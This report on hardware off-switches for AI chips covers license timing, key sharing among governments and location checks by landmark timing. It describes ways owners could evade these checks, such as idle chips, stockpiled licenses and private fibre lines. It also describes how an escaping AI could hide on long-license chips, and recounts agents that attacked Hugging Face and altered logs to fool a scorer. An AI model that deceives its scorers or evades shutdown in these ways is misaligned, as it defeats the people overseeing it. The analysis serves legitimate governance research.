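
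Engineers could design a larger enclosure around a tray or rack more quickly, because it would not have to fit each model of chip so closely. But the more chips an enclosure holds, the more often one will fail, and opening the enclosure for repairs gives an attacker an opportunity. The owner could install spare chips and never open the enclosure, but this works only if the working chips can route around a failed one. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

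They think the most promising place for outsiders to add a guarantee processor is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Several companies make these controllers, and Amazon already uses its own to keep customers' data apart. A company other than the chipmaker could build one without knowing the chip's internal design. But a network controller handles traffic between servers, while chips in the same server also exchange data over direct links. An owner could bypass the controller and keep a single server working unless the enclosure and wiring closed off every other route.

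### Choosing between the two designs

Ansari sees the main difference between the designs as redundancy versus concentration. Security blocks have no protective shell, so each is open to attack, but there are thousands of them. FlexHEG has one strong perimeter, and an attacker who gets through it has only one processor left to defeat.

| | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker must defeat | Most of the blocks on each chip, or a weakness they share | One enclosure and the processor inside it |
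| What the authorizer can stop | Everything on the chip | Everything, or chosen work such as large training runs |
| Changes after sale | None to the circuits or built-in keys | New rules and new signatories, through signed updates |
| Chips already sold | Cannot receive it | Might receive an added processor and enclosure |
| Data leaving the site at each renewal | About 10 kilobytes per chip | None, if licenses expire by a clock inside the device |

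The last row affects how short a license can be. Short licenses let an authorizer stop chips sooner but give owners more work. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending licenses into an isolated site through a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. The site could then receive new licenses constantly with no risk of leaking data through that link. Security blocks could not use a data diode alone, because their nonces must be sent out of the site.

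FlexHEG could slow the chip down even for owners who obey every rule. Ansari writes that nobody has yet dealt with the overhead of passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over its fastest links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3 percent of the chip's own, and that encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11 percent. They would normally consider an overhead of 1 or 2 percent acceptable, or 5 percent if regulations demand it. Encrypting memory traffic would exceed both limits, but they plan to keep the memory inside the enclosure, which makes that encryption unnecessary.

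For international agreements, Ansari prefers an enclosed processor. For domestic rules, he would start with the performance counters that chips already have, which are cheap to use but easy for a determined owner to manipulate. Security blocks look stronger for the narrower purpose of halting chips in an emergency, because they don't depend on knowing what a chip is doing and an attacker has far more to break. But they can only be built into future chips. A chipmaker could use both security blocks and an enclosure, and Petrie lists enclosures among the extra defenses for his blocks.

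### Splitting the keys between governments

Whoever holds the signing key can keep every chip running or stop them all. One way to share that power is to give each government its own private key. Petrie and Aarne describe how a chip would count approvals for a firmware update, and licenses could work the same way. The chip ignores signatures from unknown or repeated signers, checks the rest, and accepts the update if enough are valid. Minor changes can require a simple majority, and replacing the whole system a larger one. An update can also change who can sign future updates.

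Another method is a threshold signature. Each government holds a share of a single private key, and a set number of shares together can produce one ordinary signature, so no government needs the whole key. The chip checks only one signature, which helps because the checking circuit in its security block has to be small.

Both methods require choosing how many governments must agree. If there are *n* governments and each license needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making it harder to keep the chips running makes it easier to stop them. With five governments, the choices look like this:

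| Signatures each license needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One government can keep all the chips running |
| 3 | 3 | Three allies can halt chips in the other two countries |
| 5 | 1 | One hostile or unreachable government halts every chip |

If one government's signature were enough to license a chip, a government that wanted to race ahead could sign its own licenses. Other governments could stop its chips only if its licenses also needed signatures from them, but they could then shut down its chips for any other reason too. This makes governments reluctant to join. Petrie and colleagues mention licenses that any one government could sign and licenses that all or most governments must sign, but don't choose between them.

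Stopping chips by changing the rules takes more governments than stopping them by refusing licenses. Suppose new rules and licenses each need signatures from four of the five governments. Two governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign licenses, but a ban on large training runs needs four to agree, and the old rule stays in force if two refuse. Petrie and colleagues suggest giving rules an expiry date, after which the chip stops or falls back to its baseline. If the governments then failed to agree on a new rule, the chips would be restricted instead of keeping their old permission.

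Governments would also have to protect the signing keys from loss and theft. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled, and he recommends encrypted backups in several countries. If someone stole a private key, the authorizer could not cancel it on chips already made, because their security blocks have the public keys built in. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

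Sharing the keys is not enough if one country builds the hardware that checks them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that two rival blocs each make a guarantee processor and that every device contain both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. This would prevent either bloc from secretly letting its own chips break the rules, but either bloc could also shut down the other's chips by making its processor deliberately give wrong answers. Aarne and Petrie note the risk of sabotage and suggest using three processors, with the majority deciding.

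Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones. A smaller batch would be much more likely to escape inspection.

### How close the designs are to use

Ansari's taxonomy grades 20 ways of governing AI through hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Checking location with software is near-term. Built-in off-switches and remote disablement both require research and development, but Ansari also considers remote disablement politically speculative because countries that import chips would not want to give another state power over them. He also grades control by several key holders as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers have not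 settled how to manage the keys, who should hold them, or what happens when one holder does not respond.

These grades are one researcher's reading of published work, and where sources disagreed he chose the more cautious grade. He notes that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. There has also been some work on parts of FlexHEG, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use. The prototype could help an inspector check what a chip is doing, but it does not test whether a guarantee processor can stop the chip against its owner's wishes.

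A successful prototype would improve the technical grades but would not settle the political objection. Ansari compares the problem with nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects countries with their consent and cannot shut down their reactors remotely. An off-switch shared among governments would let them shut down data centers remotely.

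## Calculations: how soon a withheld license stops the chips

Nobody has timed a halt by license, because no AI chip is publicly known to need a license to run, but the design papers contain enough numbers for a rough estimate. A halt has four stages. Somebody detects the danger, officials decide to stop the chips, the authorizer stops issuing licenses, and the chips use up the licenses they already hold. Stopping time covers only the last two stages, but a dangerous AI system keeps running through all four.

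### Running out the licenses

Suppose every license lasts for a time *T* and chips renew at evenly staggered moments. After the authorizer stops signing licenses, each chip runs until its current license expires, so the share still running after a time *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*. With seven-day licenses, a seventh of the chips stop each day and the last one stops after a week.

Spare licenses delay the shutdown. If each chip holds *k* unused licenses besides the one in use, no chip stops until *kT* has passed, and the last stops after (*k* + 1)*T*. With one spare seven-day license per chip, none stop during the first week.

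Petrie's example license of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles lasts 5.8 days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles per second and 7.7 days at 1.5 billion. He would store several licenses on each chip to avoid interruptions. With a single spare, the last chip to stop would run for about 12 to 15 days.

| License length | Half the chips stopped | Last chip stopped | Last chip stopped, with one spare license each |
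|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 2 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14 days |

Stopping half of a company's chips does a lot of damage to a training run that needs most of them. With 100,000 chips on seven-day licenses, one chip would stop about every six seconds. Developers already cope with broken chips by saving the run's progress and restarting on the chips that still work, so the run would continue on fewer and fewer chips before it ended. For an AI system that is already trained, the time when the last chip stops matters most, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. The system, or the people running it, could move copies to the chips with the most time left on their licenses.

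An authorizer could instead make every license expire at the same moment, such as noon each day. A decision at 11 a.m. to withhold licenses would then stop all the chips within an hour, while after a decision at 1 p.m. they would take 23 hours to stop. On average the last chip would stop in half the time, but if the authorizer had a fault at noon, every lawful user's chips would stop at once.

Turning off the signing server takes minutes. Licenses already signed are harder to revoke, because a chip that checks them offline cannot receive a cancellation. If chipmakers distributed licenses from their own servers, as Petrie suggests, and held a month's supply there, each chip would in effect have a month of spare licenses, unless the chipmaker deleted them before owners downloaded them.

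### What short licenses cost

Six-hour licenses would stop chips fastest, but they would be hard to keep up. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip can record each used license by burning a fuse bit, and it may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. At four licenses a day, a chip with 100 spare bits would run out in 25 days and could never accept another license. In Petrie's alternative, the chip asks for each new license with a fresh nonce. This burns no bits, but the chip then depends on a prompt reply from the authorizer.

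The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* requires a separate license for every security block on every chip. With six-hour licenses, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need four billion signatures a day, or about 46,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, they would need about 460,000 a second.

Banks of ordinary servers could do that. But Petrie wants the authorizer to keep its keys in hardware security modules, specialized devices that sign messages without releasing the key, so the authorizer would need many of them. If several governments each had to sign separately, the work would multiply again. The authorizer could instead sign one message covering all of a chip's nonces, but each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that the message included its nonce.

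| License length | Licenses per chip over five years | Time to use up 100 spare bits | Signatures per second for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each | Chips that a three-hour outage would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 7,300 | 25 days | 46,000 | 50% |
| 1 day | 1,800 | 100 days | 12,000 | 13% |
| 7 days | 260 | 23 months | 1,700 | 2% |

The last column assumes that chips hold no spare licenses and renew only when the old license runs out. An *x*-hour outage at the authorizer then stops a share *x*/*T* of the chips, including those in hospitals and banks.

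Petrie proposes issuing licenses valid for days, which would leave time during an outage to restore communications or to send new licenses by satellite link or on a portable drive. But this protection also slows a halt. If every chip renews two days early to survive a two-day outage, no chip stops during the first two days of a halt.

An authorizer could reduce outages without lengthening licenses by running several signing centers in different places. But each extra center would give thieves another target, and a halt would require all of them to stop signing.

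Regulators could also give different owners different license lengths. Petrie notes that regulators can choose how many licenses each chip gets, balancing the burden on owners against the ability to halt chips in an emergency. The largest AI clusters have staff on duty around the clock and good network connections, so six-hour licenses might be manageable there, while a hospital could have a month. This would reduce the number of signatures and protect the users who would suffer most in an outage. But if an AI system escaped from a large cluster, the hospital's chips would be among the best places for it to hide, because their licenses last longer.

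### Chips without a connection

A chip at an isolated site never receives a shutdown command, so it can run until its licenses expire. The delivery schedule can matter more than the license length. If staff bring in seven one-day firmware licenses per chip every Monday, the chips can run until the following Monday. Halting them within six hours would require four deliveries a day.

Security blocks prevent advance supplies of licenses, because each license must match a nonce that the block has already generated. But a site with 100,000 chips on six-hour licenses would have to send about four gigabytes of nonces a day, which operators worried about leaks would be reluctant to allow.

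A security block's allowance falls only when the chip does work, so a chip that stays switched on but idle keeps its allowance indefinitely. An owner who expected a halt could leave some chips idle and use them weeks after the authorizer stopped signing. The halt would still cap the total work the chips could do, but the owner could choose when they did it. Petrie's firmware meter counts clock cycles instead, and a chip's clock normally keeps ticking while the chip is idle, so the allowance keeps falling. But many chips slow their clocks to save power, which would make the allowance last longer.

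Security blocks also add each new license to whatever allowance remains. A chip that received a one-day license every day but worked only half the time would build up about 15 days of unused allowance in a month. The designers could prevent this by capping the allowance at one license's worth. FlexHEG could avoid the problem by using licenses that expire by its internal clock.

Owners of chips with firmware licenses could stockpile the license files instead. Petrie proposes that regulators require attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. A chip records a license's number when it starts using that license, so a regulator that waited for this record would limit the owner to about one spare. The last chip to stop could then run for up to twice the license length after the regulator withheld new licenses.

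### Testing the "pause button"

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the strongest claim for licensing as a way to stop AI development. Its co-authors include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI. The paper calls offline licensing "a controllable pause button" that would let governments halt AI development "dynamically", even on chips they had already approved for sale. It does not specify a license length or estimate how quickly a halt would take effect.

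The paper notes that regulatory proposals often cite 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second as a threshold for a cluster's capacity and 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a first ceiling for a training run. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

With evenly staggered seven-day licenses and no spares, the average chip in that cluster could keep working for three and a half days after the authorizer stopped signing. Together, the chips could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at full speed before their licenses ran out, enough for three runs at the ceiling. Real training uses only part of a chip's peak speed, but even at a third of peak the cluster could complete one run. At full speed, one-day licenses would leave enough time for less than half a run, and six-hour licenses for about a tenth. The cluster could finish a run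 at full speed if licenses lasted more than about 55 hours, so the "pause button" could reliably stop a new run at the ceiling only if licenses lasted about two days or less.

The paper suggests measuring licenses in operations, which would let an authorizer cap the remaining computation directly. This cap would help against a large training run but much less against a finished model, which can do harm with a small fraction of the computation needed to train it.

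The paper also expects approvals to be automatic in normal conditions. This is sensible for a system that handles millions of chips, but the system would keep issuing licenses until somebody intervened, so the speed of a halt would depend on how quickly that person learned of the danger and had permission to act.

Its example of governments acting under time pressure is Operation Warp Speed, the US program that helped deliver COVID-19 vaccines within a year. That is encouraging evidence that governments could build a licensing system quickly, but it is less relevant to whether they could use one within hours.

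The delay would hardly matter for a pause that governments agree on weeks in advance. The authorizer could announce a date, stop issuing licenses that ran past it, and resume issuing them when the pause ended. Such a pause is also easy to reverse, which makes it easier to agree to. The paper rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low on tamper resistance, and says the hardware version needs years of research. Firmware licensing, which governments could have sooner, would therefore work better for a pause that chip owners accept than for one they resist.

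### Nine days to find the source

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long detection can take, even inside the company whose AI is misbehaving. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the activity that led to the breach began in May. The main attack started on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

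On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. That was nine days after the peak began and twelve days after the main attack started. According to Tom's Hardware, ten days passed before OpenAI told Hugging Face whose models had carried out the attack.

The attack spread much faster. One agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server return unrelated files, and hundreds of agents were using the method within hours, according to the analysis by METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

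Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its systems by the time the two companies spoke. But Hugging Face knew only that an AI agent was attacking, not whose agent it was. An authorizer in that position would have had to choose between halting every chip it controlled and waiting until the source was clear. If it had waited until July 20 and then withheld seven-day licenses, the last of OpenAI's chips would have stopped on July 27, two weeks after the attack peaked.

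OpenAI acted on what it learned without needing a license system. It deactivated the research model that had led the attack, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. Licenses would matter more if the developer refused to stop, or if the AI system had copied itself to computers that the developer did not control.

This is one incident, and it may overstate future delays. OpenAI was running the models without some of the safeguards it uses for public products, and it says it has since improved its monitoring. It also conceded in its report that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. But future delays could be longer. The agents put a lot of effort into altering the records of their actions to fool the test's automated scorer, and a system trying to avoid a shutdown would have more reason to hide. An outside regulator would probably also learn of the danger later than the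 developer, unless the developer had to report it immediately.

### From decision to order

A US order from June 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a government can act. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9 and received an emergency export-control order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order also covered Mythos 5, a related model with restricted access. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported at 12:25 a.m. the next day that the company was disabling both, so Anthropic responded within about seven hours. The order came about three days after the public release, though officials may have begun discussing it earlier.

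The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. It did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic turned the models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days.

Seven hours is a good result for a cooperative company, and Anthropic may have spent part of that time working out what the order required. But it only had to cut off customers' access to two models, and the chips behind them could keep doing other work. The order also didn't need any foreign government's agreement. An international authorizer would probably take longer to decide, except where a single government could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

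### Against the speed of a takeoff

If detecting the danger takes nine days and deciding takes three, the whole process would take 12 to 26 days, depending on the licenses. The last column below assumes instead that better monitoring and decisions agreed in advance cut those two stages to 12 hours in total.

| License length | Last chip stops, if detection takes 9 days and the decision 3 | Last chip stops, if both together take 12 hours |
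|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 12.25 days | 18 hours |
| 1 day | 13 days | 1.5 days |
| 7 days | 19 days | 7.5 days |
| 7 days, with one spare | 26 days | 14.5 days |

Moving from seven-day to six-hour licenses saves less than a week out of 19 days in the slower case, but cuts the total from more than a week to less than a day in the faster one. Short licenses are therefore worthwhile only if governments can detect a danger and decide what to do within about a day, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

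Whether 19 days would be too late depends on how fast AI improves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, in 2014. He called it slow if it took decades to centuries, moderate if it took months to years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A fast takeoff could easily be over before any chip stopped, even with six-hour licenses. A moderate one would leave time for a halt with seven-day licenses.

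Most current discussion concerns speeds between these extremes. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. At the tenfold pace in their projection, 19 days would allow up to six months' worth of progress at today's rate, and 18 hours would allow about a week's worth. Six months of progress could change the system's capabilities, including its ability to resist a halt.

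Chan and colleagues also point out that developers can use better software in AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes longer because it requires factories and construction. A software-driven intelligence explosion could run entirely on chips already installed. Stopping the sale of new chips would do little to slow it, which strengthens the argument for being able to halt existing ones.

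There is no agreement on how fast AI will improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts a gradual view, in which AI improves continuously and outsiders can observe it, with a rapid view, in which AI companies could make years of progress within weeks or months before outsiders notice. If progress is gradual, governments would have many warnings, and seven-day licenses would be short enough. If it is rapid, detection could take up most of the available time, and shorter licenses would not make up for that loss.

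*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that researchers disagreed widely about when an intelligence explosion would come and how quickly it would unfold. They agreed more about the path, expecting AI first to speed up researchers who still supervised the work, then to handle parts of projects by itself, and finally to run complete research cycles.

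If that sequence is right, an authorizer could use it to decide when to shorten licenses. It might issue seven-day licenses in normal times and switch the largest clusters to six-hour ones when AI systems began to run parts of research projects on their own. If the chips held no spare licenses, every chip in those clusters would be on a six-hour license within a week of the change. Officials would find this easier to order than a halt, since nobody's work would stop. Some of the wait for longer licenses to expire would also happen earlier, while there was still enough time to wait.

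That period may be short. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies AI timelines, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Even firmware licensing, which Petrie estimates would take twelve months, would use up most of the time before an intelligence explosion in 2027, and licenses built into new chips would arrive years after it.

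### Cutting the power at known sites

A government that knows where the chips are and controls the site does not have to wait for licenses to expire. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems that exist only in data centers. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. They rate the readiness of data-center-level controls as high, meaning that no technical hurdles remain, and that of hardware-enabled mechanisms as low, meaning that not even a working prototype exists.

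Staff can cut power or network connections in minutes, though at large sites they would also need to switch off batteries and generators. Cloud companies can close a customer's account remotely. The June order shows that a cooperative AI company can cut off access to its own models within hours. All of these methods require someone at the site or the company to obey the order, or police or soldiers who can get in. Governments have no such access to data centers in rival countries or ones they do not know about, which is where licenses would be most useful.

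Withholding licenses could also be combined with a brief power cut, which would remove the wait for current licenses to expire. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. If the authorizer stopped signing and somebody then briefly cut a site's power, chips with security blocks would stay off after the power came back, and chips with firmware licenses would resume work only if they had spare licenses in storage.

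Neither approach works well once a dangerous system has spread beyond data centers. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of the ways AI could cause catastrophe, operators can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, but stopping one component is different from stopping the wider process it belongs to. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents used an account on one outside service to relay traffic and another to store data. Halting OpenAI's chips would have stopped the agents, but the data would have stayed in the outside account.

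Barnett and colleagues think that finding a rogue system on many ordinary computers could be "effectively impossible". The last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, and attacking the computers with cyberweapons. They are unsure whether any of these would work. A licensing scheme for AI chips would not help in this case, because personal computers would not need licenses to run.

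## Trials and deployment: checking where a chip is

A government can cut the power only at data centers it knows about, so it first has to locate the chips. Location checks are further along than any off-switch design. Researchers have tried them on real GPUs, and Nvidia offers software that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. Location checks don't stop a chip, but an authorizer could use them to learn which chips are still within its reach.

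### From a reply time to a distance

Later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Brass and Aarne advise against relying on GPS, because researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment and the signals may not reach chips inside a data center. They prefer a timing method that uses landmark servers, which are ordinary computers at known places. The steps below follow their paper and an unsigned technical outline with the same title, which draws on interviews with seven professors.

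1. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. The ordinary processor in the same server passes the reply back over the internet, because most AI chips cannot do that themselves.
2. The landmark repeats the exchange, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only slow a reply down.
3. The landmark converts that time into the greatest possible distance, which gives a circle on the map.
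4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A radio or laser link could be faster than fiber, and a regulator worried about that would assume the full speed of light, which widens the circle to a radius of 1,500 kilometers. The wider circle is safer, but fewer chips pass the check. Brass and Aarne tried that assumption on real timing data and thought that chips close to a landmark might fail more than half the time to prove they were close.

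One example of the method uses a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data center in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach it, so a chip in that data center must be within 933 kilometers of the landmark and cannot be in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers away. It could therefore be in China or outside it, and a regulator would have to investigate.

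A location check can also fail to rule out China for a chip that has never moved. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* cites a round trip of 10 milliseconds between Microsoft's data centers in central and southern Korea. If a chip in the south took that long to answer a landmark in Seoul, the check would show only that the chip was within 1,000 kilometers of Seoul. The reply would have to arrive within 3.9 milliseconds to rule out China, which is 390 kilometers from Seoul, and within 0.38 milliseconds to rule out North Korea, which is 38 kilometers away.

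Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. Brass and Aarne found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. Putting landmarks close to the data centers lets an honest chip answer quickly even over a poor route.

### What a network of landmarks would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia are closer to China and Russia, so they would need about one per large city. The whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Brass and Aarne tentatively estimate that each server would cost up to $3,000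 to install and up to $6,500 a year to run, so 40 servers would cost at most about $900,000 over three years.

Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each. That matches the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which also allows up to $1 million to develop the firmware. The paper describes this as still small next to a large chipmaker's profits and includes timing checks among the methods that could be ready in about a year.

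### Trials on real chips

Public accounts of the demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 give little detail. Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100s used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, which suggests that landmarks could run on existing infrastructure. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, writes that working prototypes exist and that timing can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). None of these accounts identifies who ran the tests or gives the number of chips or the measured error. The demonstrations are evidence of little more than an H100's ability to answer a timed challenge.

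The most detailed measurements are of other Nvidia chips. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented GPUs from cloud companies and tested whether the machines were where the companies claimed. Two of the tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. They also checked the timings against decoy sites in other cities, which a good test should reject.

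| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the tightest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 decoys rejected |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 decoys rejected |
| Machine advertised as being in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Right continent; nine decoys rejected, Reykjavik wrongly accepted |

The distance to the nearest landmark accounted for most of the difference in error. The B200 had a landmark with a round-trip time of less than a millisecond, while the nearest useful landmark to the V100 was much farther away. An error of 80 kilometers therefore looks realistic where landmarks are dense, but the V100's error was more than three times as large. According to the unsigned outline, earlier academic work located ordinary internet computers with similar errors of about 100 kilometers, using 80 landmarks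 in Europe and 450 in the United States.

One of the 169 devices that answered in the B200 test reported a physically impossible time, probably because its owner had registered the wrong position. Alpay and Alpay discarded this reading because it disagreed with all the others. An authorizer would also need to discard such outliers, since a single landmark registered in the wrong place could otherwise appear to prove that a chip had moved when it had not.

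These tests were easier than real enforcement would be. The devices timed the server's network connection without waiting for the GPU to sign anything. The forum post includes a guess that signing would take less than a millisecond, but every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the circle's radius. Alpay and Alpay identified each GPU separately, from tiny differences in how fast its parts reach memory. They joined the two measurements in one record, but that does not prove that the GPU was in the machine that answered the timing messages. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, also propose recognizing chips by such hardware fingerprints, because an owner might extract a stored key. In small tests, their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips.

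### How an owner could fake a location

An owner can delay a chip's replies. In an experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, added delays shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. The defense is to treat a slow reply as a failed check, so that an owner gains nothing by adding delay.

Making replies faster is harder but could help a smuggler more. Honest chips rarely reply as fast as physics allows, so a landmark has to allow them some slack. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 kilometers from Gdansk in Poland, and a signal through a straight fiber would take 1 millisecond to get there and back. If a landmark in Gdansk accepted any reply within 2 milliseconds, a chip in Kaliningrad could pass by using a nearly straight private line. Brass and Aarne estimate that leasing such a line would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month,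 which a state or a large smuggling operation could afford.

The unsigned outline would have landmarks time each other to learn how delay usually relates to distance. This shrinks the circles because a landmark no longer has to assume that every signal traveled at top speed. But it also makes it easier to use a fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it is. An authorizer has to choose between a smaller circle and a larger one that no connection is fast enough to defeat.

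An attacker could also take over the landmarks. Brass and Aarne cite work in which controlling a third of them shifted the apparent location by about 700 kilometers. They warn against placing landmarks where a hostile state could reach them, although landmarks inside a country give the best measurements there.

They expect timing checks to deter companies that fear discovery and to make secret cheating harder, because a cheater would have to keep a false position consistent all the time. A central registry of chips would add to the difficulty, since a smuggler would need chips registered near their real location. A government that does not mind being caught could keep running its chips at a higher cost, and in a takeoff it could also stop answering the checks.

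### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install themselves. It reads telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about its own condition. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* lists power, memory, errors and configurations among these. The tool can also estimate a chip's location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the estimate's accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based services, which is enough to indicate a country. Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, because those chips have stronger attestation than the H100's generation.

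Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence cannot affect a chip. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the company told reporters that the telemetry is "read only", so its servers cannot write anything back, and that "There is no kill switch". If Nvidia's description of its own software is accurate, the company could use the tool to learn that a chip was in the wrong country but not to slow the chip down.

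The tool was optional at first, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use it, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they held and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* also reports that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

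Nvidia said that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about as many as a single frontier developer might use. The figure shows that this kind of software can run on a large number of chips. It does not show how many are in places where diversion is likely, because it includes customers who chose the tool for its original purpose of keeping machines healthy. A halt would need software that reaches as many chips and can also disable them.

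### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing (published November 12, 2026; summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

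Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has publicly confirmed his account. But Nvidia's actions support it. The company had already announced a tool that estimates location, and CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". The association may still be right to call such checks "untested". Nvidia can time replies from chips whose owners install its software and don't tamper with the network, but no public trial on AI chips appears to have involved an owner trying to deceive the landmarks.

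Foster also told the magazine that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. A chip's location could then affect whether it runs.

### What a location check adds to a halt

Location records would help officials who want to stop a large number of chips decide where to send police and whose licenses to refuse. An error of 44 or 270 kilometers is too large to identify a building, so officials would need to compare the estimates with a registry of data centers. A chip that responds from the right area is probably at its registered address, where someone can cut the power.

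A sudden change in a chip's recorded reply time may mean that somebody has moved it, although Brass and Aarne note that a new network route would have the same effect. A chip that stops replying is harder to interpret, because it may be broken, switched off or in transit. Normal failure rates help rule out breakage when many chips stop replying at once. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or little more than one a day. If 5,000 stopped replying overnight, chip failures could not explain it, though a cut cable might.

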